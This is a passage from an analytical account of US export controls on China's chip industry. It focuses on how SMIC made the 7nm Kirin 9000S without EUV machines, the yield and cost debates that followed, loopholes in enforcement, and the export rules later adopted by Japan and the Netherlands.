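The rules for Huawei and SMIC had depended on who the buyer was, but for AI chips that hardly mattered any more. Even an American company with a data center in China needed a license. In *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), the law firm Gibson Dunn called the result "an effective embargo" on the technology for making certain advanced chips and supercomputers. BIS called it "targeted." Both descriptions are fair, because the rule left most of the chip trade unrestricted but was meant to stop nearly all sales of the products it covered.

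BIS expected the rule to add about 1,700 license applications a year, of which 1,600 would be for advanced chips and the computers containing them. It expected only 25 under the end-use control on factories and toolmakers. Sellers have little reason to apply when they know BIS will probably refuse.

The rule also targeted capabilities Chinese companies already had. SMIC was selling 7nm chips by then, so a limit at 16/14nm was well behind its most advanced chips. CSIS concluded that the United States was trying to "actively degrade China's technological maturity below its current level" and put SMIC's 14nm line out of business. BIS never stated this aim and wrote instead of limiting China's ability to "obtain" chipmaking capabilities.

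The rule's treatment of repairs supports the CSIS reading. Chinese companies that had legally bought AI chips could generally still get replacement parts and software updates. Factories above the thresholds lost access to American parts and servicing for machines they had also bought legally, and BIS allowed no standing exceptions. A policy meant only to prevent further progress would not have needed to cut off support for machines the factories already owned.

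CSIS called the rule a "devastating blow" for China's makers of advanced chips and thought that some factories might have to slow or halt production without American parts and support. It also noted that Chinese companies, expecting the controls, had bought far more equipment than they were likely to need soon. BIS could make those machines harder to maintain but couldn't take them back. Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, which contained the 7nm chip, less than eleven months after BIS issued the rule.

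## How did SMIC make a 7nm phone chip without EUV machines?

Huawei began selling the Mate60 Pro on August 29, 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. The company didn't say who had made the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S. Global Times, a Chinese state-controlled newspaper, repeated a rumor that the chip was made on a 5nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions*. The chip could also have come from the processors Huawei stockpiled before the 2020 rules cut off its supply from TSMC.

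### Inside the Kirin 9000S

Hutcheson writes in *Huawei Strikes Back* that TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and sells its findings, had the phone in its Ottawa laboratory less than a week after the launch. Its engineers removed the epoxy around the processor and found a newly made chip with features they recognized from SMIC's other products.

TechInsights reported that the chip covered 107 square millimeters, compared with 105 for its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei at 5nm. The new chip's smallest features were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than any TechInsights had seen at 5nm, which counted against the Global Times rumor. The engineers measured the pitch, or repeat distance, of the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry current), the gates (strips that cross the fins and switch the current on and off) and the lowest wiring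 layers, and concluded that the chip was 7nm. A second teardown, Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*, also identifies the process as SMIC's 7nm N+2.

TechInsights sells N+2's exact pitches to subscribers. But Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a newer Huawei processor and reported how much its dimensions had shrunk since N+2, so most of N+2's dimensions can be found by division. The table compares them with those of TSMC's first 7nm process, from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*. A cell is a small standard block of transistors that designers lay out in rows.

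| | TSMC's first 7nm process | SMIC's N+2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57nm | 63nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layers | 40nm | 40–44nm |
| Height of the densest cell | 240nm | 252nm |

SMIC's dimensions are up to about 10% looser than TSMC's, which is close enough to put the two processes in the same class.

The evidence that SMIC worked without EUV machines is indirect. TechInsights can see a chip's structures, materials and dimensions in a teardown, but it can't identify the machines that made it, Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*. ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, had not shipped any to mainland China, according to Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022).

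### The bitcoin chip of 2022

SMIC's 7nm work had become public a year before the phone came out. In July 2022, TechInsights reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have made a 7nm processor for a cryptocurrency-mining machine. MinerVa, the Chinese company selling the machine, said on its website that mass production had begun in July 2021. The chip measured only 19.3 square millimeters, and each machine held 360, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. SemiAnalysis called the process N+2 at the time, but TechInsights identified it as N+1.

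The N in these names stands for SMIC's 14nm process. SMIC did not call N+1 a 7nm process and preferred to compare it with 14nm, according to eeNews Europe's *China's Innosilicon tapes out on SMIC's nearly 7nm process*. Liang Mengsong, SMIC's co-chief executive, said N+1 used 57% less power than 14nm and shrank logic circuits by 63%. But it was only 20% faster, while the industry expected a 35% gain from a new generation. Liang therefore intended N+1 for low-power chips and N+2 for faster ones, according to *China's chipmaking giant SMIC's N+1 process makes tape-out breakthrough*.

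Whether N+1 counts as 7nm depends on what one measures. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, called the process 7nm "class" but found that its gates and wiring had the same pitch as in TSMC's 10nm process, and that its fins were further apart. N+1 still fitted 89 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 91 million for TSMC's first 7nm process, because SMIC used more compact cells. These were six wiring tracks high, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's 10nm process, and needed less space between them.

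SemiAnalysis thought early images suggested a close copy of TSMC's 7nm process. Jones accepted that SMIC might have adopted parts of it, but noted that SMIC's pitches were all looser than TSMC's and some of its cell design was more advanced, which makes a straight copy unlikely.

A mining chip is a relatively easy first product. It repeats one simple calculating circuit many times, and it is small, so each chip has a good chance of avoiding flaws. CSIS notes that it also lacks dense static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor. A phone processor has tens of millions of SRAM cells, which use some of the smallest and most tightly packed transistors on the chip. According to Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, TechInsights also found that the mining chip was less sensitive to manufacturing variations and used transistors that switch on at a higher voltage.

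The Kirin 9000S combined a 5G modem, a graphics processor, circuits for AI and camera images, and large blocks of SRAM, all of which had to work on one piece of silicon. TechInsights called SMIC's N+2 process the first commercial process from a Chinese foundry that could support a full phone chip without EUV.

N+2 probably wasn't much denser than N+1. Ahmad and Wagner put SMIC's next process, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. Adjusting for the differences in gate pitch and cell height gives about 93 million for N+2, if the cells are otherwise alike. SMIC's main advance between 2021 and 2023 seems to have been making complex chips reliably at a density it had already nearly reached.

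CSIS similarly concluded that in 2021 SMIC needed more experience with its machines, not necessarily more machines. The company had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC received significant foreign technical advice before and after October 2022, though only from non-Americans after that date.

### The limit of a single exposure

SMIC's difficulty was that its machines could not print lines as close together as a 7nm chip needs. ASML gives the standard formula for the smallest feature a lithography machine can print. Because a pitch includes a line and a gap, the smallest pitch is twice as large:

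smallest pitch = 2 × *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including how the machine lights the pattern and the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating. Engineers can lower *k*₁ with great effort, but not below the physical limit of 0.25.

The best DUV machines use 193nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. No lens working in air can exceed 1, so these "immersion" machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. With a *k*₁ of 0.28, the smallest pitch is 2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 80nm, and at the physical limit of *k*₁ it would be 71nm.

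ASML's specifications agree with the formula. *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, ASML's page for one of its immersion machines, lists features down to 40nm, or 38nm with lighting suited to lines running in a single direction. These correspond to pitches of 80nm and 76nm.

N+2's lowest wiring has a pitch of 40 to 44nm, about half the smallest pitch the machine can print in a single exposure. An EUV machine with 13.5nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.33 could print a 40nm pitch with a *k*₁ of 0.49, which leaves a comfortable margin.

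### How multi-patterning works

The simplest way around the limit is to print half the lines, etch them, and then print the other half in the gaps. The second exposure must line up almost perfectly with the first. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 20nm wide. If the second set lands 3nm too far left, the gaps will alternate between 17nm and 23nm. Wires separated by the narrower gaps may then interfere with each other or even touch.

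Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by growing the new lines on the sides of the old ones:

1. A lithography machine prints lines at a pitch of 80nm in a temporary material, and etching trims each line to a width of 20nm.
2. A deposition machine covers everything with an even film 20nm thick, including the sides of the lines.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces. Because it etches straight down, it leaves a thin wall standing on each side of every line.
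4. Another etch removes the original lines but not the walls. Each line has left two walls behind, so the pitch is now 40nm.
5. The walls act as a stencil for etching the layer below.

This produces long parallel lines, which aren't yet a circuit. The factory needs further exposures to cut them into separate pieces.

In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the factory repeats the process, using the first set of walls as the lines on which to grow the next. This reduces the pitch to about 20nm. Jones notes that this is fine enough for any 3nm process, although making all the cuts would take many extra masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each exposure.

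TSMC combined these methods in its first 7nm process. According to WikiChip Fuse, it used quadruple patterning only for the fins, which have a pitch of 30nm, so it could start from lines 120nm apart. It used double patterning for the gates and the five lowest wiring layers. Most of the wiring above them has a pitch of 76nm, which a machine can print in one exposure. SMIC has not published its recipe for N+2, but double patterning can produce all the pitches in the table.

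### What the extra steps cost

Each additional exposure needs its own mask and more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. When TSMC introduced EUV more widely in its 6nm process, one mask could replace two to four, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update*. A factory without EUV has to keep all of those steps, so wafers take longer to finish and yields are probably lower, as James says of 7nm production with DUV in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*.

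The self-aligned method doesn't remove alignment errors completely, because the cuts and the vertical connections between layers still have to be positioned accurately. ASML specifies that its NXT:1980Di can align one layer with another to within 1.6nm if the same machine prints both, and within 2.5nm if different machines do. An error of 2.5nm is an eighth of the width of a 20nm line.

The method can also space the walls unevenly. In the example above, each gap between walls should be 20nm wide. If the original lines come out 22nm wide, the gaps where the lines used to be will be 22nm and the others will be 18nm. Quadruple patterning adds a second round of such errors. Any step can also leave behind a particle or a damaged line that ruins the chip.

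Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography accounts for only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by roughly 20%. The estimate excludes the cost of any extra faulty chips. The increase should be smaller at 7nm because fewer layers are too fine for a single exposure.

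TSMC had already shown that a foundry could make 7nm chips profitably with DUV machines. It used them to make Huawei's 7nm phone processor, the Kirin 980, in 2018, five years before the Mate60 Pro. Hutcheson was surprised by how many people in 2023 thought that making 7nm chips without EUV was impossible or uneconomical.

SMIC's success wasn't guaranteed. Intel fell years behind schedule with its comparable 10nm process, which also relies on DUV. Doug O'Laughlin, an industry analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, argued that SMIC had done in less time, and under restrictions, what Intel had struggled to do. The comparison somewhat overstates SMIC's achievement, because Intel was among the first to try, while SMIC could study finished 7nm chips and hire engineers who had worked at TSMC.

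### Which DUV machines SMIC needed

Hutcheson warns against treating all DUV machines as the same. The alignment error on ASML's immersion machines fell from 3nm on a model introduced in 2010 to 1.4nm on the NXT:2000i, according to Raaijmakers (2021). An older machine may use the same light and a similar lens but place its patterns too inaccurately for 7nm.

The most important machines for 7nm were the NXT:1980i and its variants. ASML (2015) announced the first shipment of the NXT:1980Di that September and said it had designed the machine for the growing demands of multi-patterning. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC used the original 1980i to expand its 7nm production to more than 100,000 wafers a month, and that Intel also used the series. SMIC could still import these machines in September 2023, though the licensing rules later changed. Some older machines were also useful, because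 ASML could upgrade its previous model, the NXT:1970Ci, to the same performance at the customer's factory.

Nobody outside SMIC has shown which machines printed the Kirin 9000S. Patel and colleagues point to the 1980 series, while Tom's Hardware mentions the more precise NXT:2000i.

Multi-patterning also determines how many machines a factory needs. Patel and colleagues say that N+2 has more than 60 lithography layers, of which about 40 are critical. They cautiously assumed that 60 layers needed a 1980-class machine, and that each machine could expose 165 wafers an hour, half the speed ASML advertises for the newest version. A factory finishing 30,000 wafers a month would then need 1.8 million exposures a month, or about 15 machines running day and night. They had heard that SMIC would have 15 immersion machines in its first 7nm factory by mid-2024. The estimate allows no time for maintenance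 and rests partly on rumors about SMIC's plans, but it suggests a fairly small number of machines could support a large phone business.

### How many of the chips worked?

A factory can afford to throw away most of its chips if the government covers the loss, but it then needs far more wafers and machines to supply the same number of phones. SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, therefore became the main point of dispute after the teardown.

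Some commentators put SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, at 10%. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* said it could be as low as 15%, without explaining the figure. Patel and colleagues called the 10% claim "nonsense." They had heard from sources in China, in what they described as hearsay, that SMIC's process had about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, roughly twice the rate of TSMC's 5nm and 6nm processes. TSMC used a baseline of 0.09 when it presented its 7nm process in 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse.

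Yield and defect rate are related by the formula used earlier for the H100's chance of having no flaws: yield is *e* to the power of −(chip area × defects per unit of area). At the rumored rate of 0.14 defects per square centimeter, the Kirin 9000S, with an area of 1.07 square centimeters, would have a yield of 86%. An AI chip of 6.65 square centimeters, which is still smaller than Nvidia's H100, would have a yield of 39%. A 10% yield on the phone chip would mean about 2.15 defects per square centimeter, 15 times the rumored rate.

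| Chip | Area (sq cm) | Yield at 0.09 defects per sq cm | Yield at 0.14 | Yield at 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa mining chip | 0.193 | 98% | 97% | 66% |
| Kirin 9000S | 1.07 | 91% | 86% | 10% |
| AI chip in the example | 6.65 | 55% | 39% | almost 0 |
| Largest chip the NXT:1980Di can expose | 8.58 | 46% | 30% | almost 0 |

The last column helps explain why a foundry might start with mining chips. On a process so poor that nine in ten phone processors fail, two-thirds of the mining chips would still work, but only about one AI chip in 1.6 million would be perfect. So the disagreement over the phone chip was also about whether SMIC could soon make AI chips.

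The formula counts only defects that stop a chip from working. Other chips work but run too slowly or use too much power, and these parametric yield losses are often larger. The share of usable phone chips would therefore be below 86% even if the rumor was right.

Patel and colleagues offered two other pieces of evidence. In TechInsights' images, the fins and the lowest wires looked straight and even, whereas a poor process tends to leave them wavy. In speed tests posted on Chinese forums, different Mate60 Pro phones performed about the same. By contrast, when Samsung had trouble making Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 phone processor, the speed of supposedly identical chips varied by as much as 10%.

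Both observations come from chips that had passed SMIC's and Huawei's tests, so they are weak evidence about the ones that failed. Huawei could also have kept the phones consistent by rejecting a large share of the chips, or by setting a speed that most of them could reach. The processor's clock speeds were in fact fairly low, with a maximum of 2.62GHz.

Huawei's sales plans are better evidence against the 10% figure. CSIS reports that the company expected to sell roughly 40 million phones in 2023, about half of them with the new chip. A wafer has room for about 600 chips of this size, so 20 million processors would take about 39,000 wafers at a yield of 86% and 333,000 at 10%. The larger number is eleven months of output from a factory making 30,000 wafers a month, and SMIC's first 7nm factory was not yet fully equipped. Huawei could hardly have planned on those sales if it expected a 10%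 yield. But these were only plans, and a yield of, say, 50% would have been enough to meet them.

Andrew Lu, an analyst quoted by TrendForce, assumed a yield of 80% when he estimated how many wafers Huawei would need. He also assumed that the chip covered 169 square millimeters, far more than TechInsights measured. Together, these figures imply about 0.13 defects per square centimeter. That is very close to the rumored rate, but it doesn't confirm it, because Lu assumed the yield.

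### How good was the chip?

Patel and colleagues judged the Kirin 9000S about as fast and power-efficient as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 and 8 Gen 1, which they described as one to two years old. The 888 dates from December 2020, so the gap was closer to two to three years. TrendForce also put the chip two to three years behind the flagship processors that Qualcomm and MediaTek were about to launch. Hutcheson put it two to two and a half generations behind Apple and Samsung. Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, announced in September 2023, had a 3nm processor made by TSMC.

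The Kirin 9000S and the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 both contain the A510, a small processor core designed by the British company Arm, so comparing the two versions of the core comes close to isolating the manufacturing process from the design. Patel and colleagues found that SMIC's version roughly matched Samsung's in speed and power use, although Samsung used a 4nm-class process. That is an impressive result for SMIC, but Samsung's process was weak, as its trouble with yield shows. The result therefore doesn't establish that N+2 could match 4nm chips from TSMC.

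Huawei's engineers had far fewer transistors to work with on N+2 than on TSMC's 5nm process. WikiChip Fuse estimates that the 5nm process fits about 171 million transistors into a square millimeter, nearly twice as many as N+2, and the Kirin 9000S is almost the same size as the 5nm Kirin 9000. Huawei seems to have saved space by using fewer AI cores. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Kirin 9000 had two large AI cores and a small one, while its successors on N+2 had one of each.

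The design was strong in other ways. Huawei developed its own main processor cores and graphics processor, and it built the 5G modem into the same piece of silicon, which Apple had not yet done. Patel and colleagues rated the modem equal to Qualcomm's best. CSIS considered the chip at least as well designed as the best Western phone processors of the 7nm era.

It isn't clear what software Huawei used to design the chip. The company announced only in March 2023 that it had design tools for 14nm chips, which was too late for a 7nm processor already close to production. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used pirated American software. Ahmad and Wagner instead take the Kirin 9000S and its successors as evidence that Huawei already had its own tools. Either set of tools could have produced the chip, so its existence doesn't show which one Huawei used.

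## What did the 7nm chip show about the controls in 2023?

Chinese state media treated the Mate60 Pro as proof that American pressure had not worked. China Daily's *Huawei smartphone thumbs nose at US sanctions* (2023) appeared a week after the launch, and TechCentral quoted another editorial's claim that US "extreme suppression has failed." China Daily's *US cannot deprive China of right to development* (2023) predicted more such shocks for anyone who hoped to stop China's progress with export controls.

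Some Americans also thought the controls were failing, but they wanted stricter ones. Patel and colleagues, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the thresholds and enforcement were too weak to stop China from making 7nm or even 5nm chips. They believed the United States and its allies could still halt the Chinese chip industry by restricting immersion lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks and a long list of other equipment. Republican committee chairs, in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), complained that BIS had kept granting licenses to companies such as SMIC. They wanted to cut off SMIC and Huawei completely and prosecute their executives.

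The Commerce Department played down the chip. Secretary Raimondo told a U.S. House committee on September 19 that the launch had upset her but she had no evidence China could make 7nm chips "at scale." In December, Kendler, the department's head of export licensing, said the chip's performance and yield might not be good enough for the market.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the main CSIS paper about the phone, took a position between these views. He called the chip "a legitimate breakthrough" but pointed out that controls can fall short of their goals and still be useful.

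These people were often answering different questions, such as whether SMIC could make a 7nm phone chip, how many it could make, and what each would cost. An answer to one of these doesn't settle the others.

### Whether SMIC could make the chip

The TechInsights teardown left little doubt that SMIC could make the chip. The December 2020 policy was meant to keep SMIC from advancing beyond 10nm, and the October 2022 rules to push it back to processes less advanced than 14nm. The controls had plainly missed these targets, since SMIC's best process had improved.

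Kendler (2023), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, cited SMIC's removal of 14nm from the services listed on its website as one of two signs that the 2022 rules were working. This is weak evidence, because a company under American restrictions has good reasons to advertise less. According to CSIS, DigiTimes Asia had reported in June 2023 that SMIC was still delivering 14nm chips to customers.

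Kendler's other sign, which matters more, was that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the only Chinese maker of lithography machines for chip factories, had made no major advance beyond 90nm. SMIC had made the chip with foreign machines, including some from Applied Materials, Lam Research and ASML, according to *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024). The Chinese editorials therefore claimed too much, because Huawei and SMIC had shown that they could design and make an advanced chip in China, but not that China could equip the factory. Harjani (2023), in *China's Chip Industry*, a commentary from Singapore, likewise saw the launch as showing both the limits of American controls and China's remaining bottlenecks.

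Kendler also told lawmakers, fairly, that the chip performed worse than the one Huawei had years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips* reports that the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made at 5nm in 2020, ran at higher clock speeds. But Huawei's chips got worse because the 2020 rules cut it off from TSMC, so the comparison is little evidence of what the 2022 rules on Chinese factories, which Kendler was defending, achieved.

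American officials also seemed surprised by the phone. On September 5 Sullivan, the national security adviser, said he would not comment until the government knew more about the chip. Yet CSIS found that reports that Huawei would return to 5G phones with a 7nm chip from SMIC had spread so widely by July that Chinese executives were discussing them in public.

### How many chips it could make

Raimondo did not define "at scale," and the early sales figures didn't show whether production had reached that level. Huawei had sold 800,000 of the phones by September 1 and soon raised its production estimate to between 15 and 17 million, according to The China Project's *Huawei's latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions*. CSIS assumed 550 chips per wafer, and its industry sources put the yield at roughly 50%. At those rates, SMIC needed only about 2,900 wafers for the first 800,000 phones.

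One industry source told CSIS that SMIC had capacity for 35,000 wafers a month at 14nm and 7nm combined, and was using about a third of it for 7nm. That third would yield about 38 million phone chips a year, nearly twice as many as Huawei needed for its 2023 sales plans. SMIC may have had this capacity even though Raimondo could truthfully say she had seen no evidence of it.

Analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC-made processors. At a 50% yield, this would take about 18,000 wafers a month. In October 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's N+2 capacity was approaching 20,000 a month. SMIC could therefore probably supply a large phone business, but not a large share of the world market, because its capacity was still small by TSMC's standards.

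AI chips were a harder case. Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could produce more than 10 million working chips the size of Nvidia's H100 each year, even if half the chips made were defective. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are generous. SMIC would have to stop making phone processors on those wafers, and someone would have to supply high-bandwidth memory for every chip. A 50% yield is also optimistic for such a large chip. At the defect rate they had heard for SMIC, only about 32% of H100-sized chips would be free of defects, although spare blocks would make some of the others usable.

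In January 2024, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, still doubted that SMIC could reach high volumes without EUV machines. "The yield is going to kill you," he told Bloomberg. Wennink knew the technology well, but ASML was also selling DUV machines to China, and governments would have less reason to restrict those machines if they couldn't support volume production.

### What the chips cost

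Several skeptics accepted that SMIC could make 7nm chips but doubted that it could afford to keep doing so. Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch, in a separate CSIS paper, thought 7nm production without EUV would probably be unprofitable and unsustainable. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told Congress in March 2024 that no commercial company could sustain such a "low yield process," according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024).

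The table is a rough calculation of how much the yield matters. It uses Allen's assumptions of 550 chips per wafer and $10,000 per wafer, about what Apple paid TSMC at 7nm. The yields are the lowest that Schleich and Reinsch considered possible, the estimate from CSIS's industry sources, and the yield implied by the defect rate SemiAnalysis had heard.

| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip | Wafers a month for 60 million phones |
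|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 83 | $121 | 60,600 |
| 50% | 275 | $36 | 18,200 |
| 86% | 473 | $21 | 10,600 |

SMIC's wafers probably cost more than TSMC's, because SMIC had less experience and made fewer of them. Even at twice TSMC's wafer price, a chip would cost about $73 at a 50% yield. For comparison, the Tokyo research company Fomalhaut Techno Solutions estimated that Apple paid TSMC $46 for a 5nm chip and $110 for a 4nm one. Huawei could absorb a cost in that range in an expensive phone. At a 15% yield, the shortage of wafers would have been a bigger problem than the price, because SMIC's capacity was far below the 60,000 wafers a month needed.

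The Chinese government could also afford to pay for SMIC's 7nm production. Allen calculated that $4.2 billion a year would cover the foundry's entire 7nm output at 35,000 wafers a month. Reuters reported in September 2023 that China was preparing to launch a $40 billion chip fund, about ten times that amount. Estevez may have been right that an ordinary company would give up, but that was little reassurance about a state-backed foundry.

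China could still have made better use of the money and engineers elsewhere. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that China was losing time by struggling at 7nm with foreign machines when it could have been learning to make older chips with its own. But China could do both at once. According to CSIS, the ten largest Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 39% in the first half of 2023, mostly through sales of equipment for older nodes.

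### Most of the machines came before the controls

Allen's main defense of the October 2022 rules was that they had come too late for the 7nm chip to show how effective they could be. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. By its own account, it increased capacity at its main 14nm factory in Shanghai from 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 to 15,000 by the end of 2020, less than two weeks after it was put on the Entity List. Most of the 14nm machines could also make 7nm chips. Some of Koc and Hawkins's sources said SMIC had obtained the American equipment for the Huawei chip before the October 2022 ban.

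Douglas Fuller, a specialist on China's chip industry, blamed "loose licensing" for the chip. The record supports him for the months after BIS listed SMIC, when it approved more than 90% of license applications from SMIC's suppliers. But SMIC could also buy, without a US license, some machines that American companies built abroad, and it could buy Dutch and Japanese machines.

Those allied countries had barely begun to restrict sales when the phone came out. Japan's rules took effect in late July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September, and ASML could deliver machines under existing licenses until the end of the year. Chinese companies used the time to buy more equipment. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of it came from the Netherlands and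 Japan.

SMIC also had to keep its machines running after the October 2022 rules cut off American parts and servicing. Estevez argued that the tools would "ossify" over time. But SMIC may have stockpiled spare parts, and Koc and Hawkins report that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China after American companies withdrew their staff. Industry sources told CSIS that South Korean companies were also supplying parts and maintenance for American equipment.

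Even if SMIC had bought every machine legally, it probably still broke US law by selling the chips to Huawei. The August 2020 rule on sales to Huawei applies regardless of when the chipmaker got its equipment, and it covers sales inside China. When the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked whether SMIC had violated the controls, Estevez answered, "Potentially, yes." The first version of the rule, from May 2020, had led TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei. But TSMC depended on continued access to American equipment. SMIC had already lost much of that access, so it had less reason to obey.

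### How a 28nm factory could help a 7nm one

The October 2022 rules left another opening because their end-use control applied to each building separately. In practice, Allen wrote, the control barred shipments to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's two most advanced factories, but not to a SMIC factory that made 28nm chips.

According to *Just the Facts*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the BIS guidance, sellers had to check which building would receive the goods and make sure the goods were only for unrestricted production. BIS expected sellers to get a signed statement from the customer and look at any other information they had.

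A deposition or etching machine for 28nm chips can often make 7nm chips too. SMIC could declare a machine for a 28nm line and then move it to SN2. It could also use the new machine to replace a similar one, which it could then move to SN2, or start a factory at 28nm and upgrade it later. A Chinese news outlet reported in 2021 that SMIC intended to start one Shanghai factory at 28nm and then move it to 14nm. A seller who didn't know of such plans could comply with the rule and still add to China's capacity for advanced chips.

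Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis claimed that SMIC was already lying to equipment companies on a large scale by ordering tools for "28nm" and using them at 7nm. CSIS's sources disagreed. One called the illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant." Others said that rumors of whole machines being diverted were entirely false, and that outside traders, rather than American companies, were diverting the parts. Nobody published proof either way, and SMIC had a large and growing 28nm business that needed equipment.

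Toolmakers might have been able to tell when a customer was making 7nm chips. In the ChinaTalk interview, Patel said that engineers often help customers adjust their machines, and that a request for help with very fine copper wiring would reveal a 7nm process, because no 14nm process uses wires that close together. But the 2022 rules had made American companies withdraw many of these engineers from China. The advanced factories lost expert help, and the US government probably had fewer people who might have noticed a machine in the wrong building.

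Finding diverted machines would also have taken more staff than BIS had. Estevez told Congress that its enforcement office had only 150 agents and that its budget for core export control work had not grown since 2010, after inflation. By October 2023 Raimondo was calling the reports about Huawei's chip "incredibly disturbing" and asking for "different tools" and more money for enforcement, according to The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Says Banned Chipmaking Equipment Still Ends Up in China* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Chinese companies were still getting American chipmaking equipment through loopholes.

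The evidence that the rule had a gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much SMIC used it, because the gap follows from the rule's text and the nature of the machines. SMIC could have made the Kirin 9000S without the gap, using equipment it already had, but the gap mattered a great deal for how far SMIC could expand.

### Why YMTC fared worse

Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, had a much harder year than SMIC. In December 2022 BIS put it on the Entity List, with a presumption that licenses would be denied for every item subject to US export regulations. YMTC had to shelve plans for a 232-layer flash memory chip, well above the 128 layers at which the October rules began to apply.

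YMTC had been trying to remove American suppliers since 2019, with more than 800 people working on this full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites. The difference in how the two companies fared probably has more to do with the restrictions than with YMTC's preparation. SMIC's listing still allowed BIS to approve sales for its older factories, which made the 28nm problem possible, while the restrictions on YMTC applied regardless of which building a machine was going to.

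The timing and the products also differed. SMIC already had nearly all the machines it needed for 7nm, while YMTC was still building an advanced factory. Making flash memory with hundreds of layers depends heavily on deposition and etching, where American companies are strong, so an American ban could do more damage even without allied help. The comparison suggests that a blanket ban works better than one based on end use, but the two companies differ too much for it to prove this.

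The damage to YMTC may not have lasted, either. By autumn 2023, the Financial Times and South China Morning Post were reporting that the company was confident enough to restart advanced production. It had government subsidies, American machines from before the ban, Dutch and Japanese equipment, and better Chinese tools than before.

This is a problem for the Republican lawmakers' proposal to cut off SMIC completely. Allen doubted that even a full ban on American sales would close SN1 and SN2. He thought the only clear way to close them was for the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to impose sudden, China-wide restrictions together, especially on raw materials. In his view, Washington's repeated threats had led Chinese companies to stockpile and find new suppliers, but it had not done enough to stop them from succeeding.

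### How the predictions turned out

Patel and colleagues expected a "true 5nm" chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimeter, but SMIC's N+3 process reached only about 113 million. That was still denser than N+2, so Estevez's prediction that SMIC's process would degrade has not come true either. SemiAnalysis also expected Chinese companies to make AI chips as good as Nvidia's A100 in significant volumes within two years. But in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

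## How were the controls on chipmaking equipment tightened?

After October 2022 SMIC could no longer rely on American machines, parts or engineers for its advanced factories, but it could still get all three from the Netherlands and Japan. Over the next two years the US government tried to cut off that supply, first by persuading the two allies to write their own rules and then by extending US law to more foreign machines.

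### Japan and the Netherlands write their own rules

Japan published its rules on May 23, 2023, and they took effect on July 23. Exporters now need a license for 23 types of equipment. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven types for deposition and four for lithography, with the rest for etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection. The rules apply to every destination, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the Japanese documents. But according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, exporters can use a simpler process for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, though not for China.

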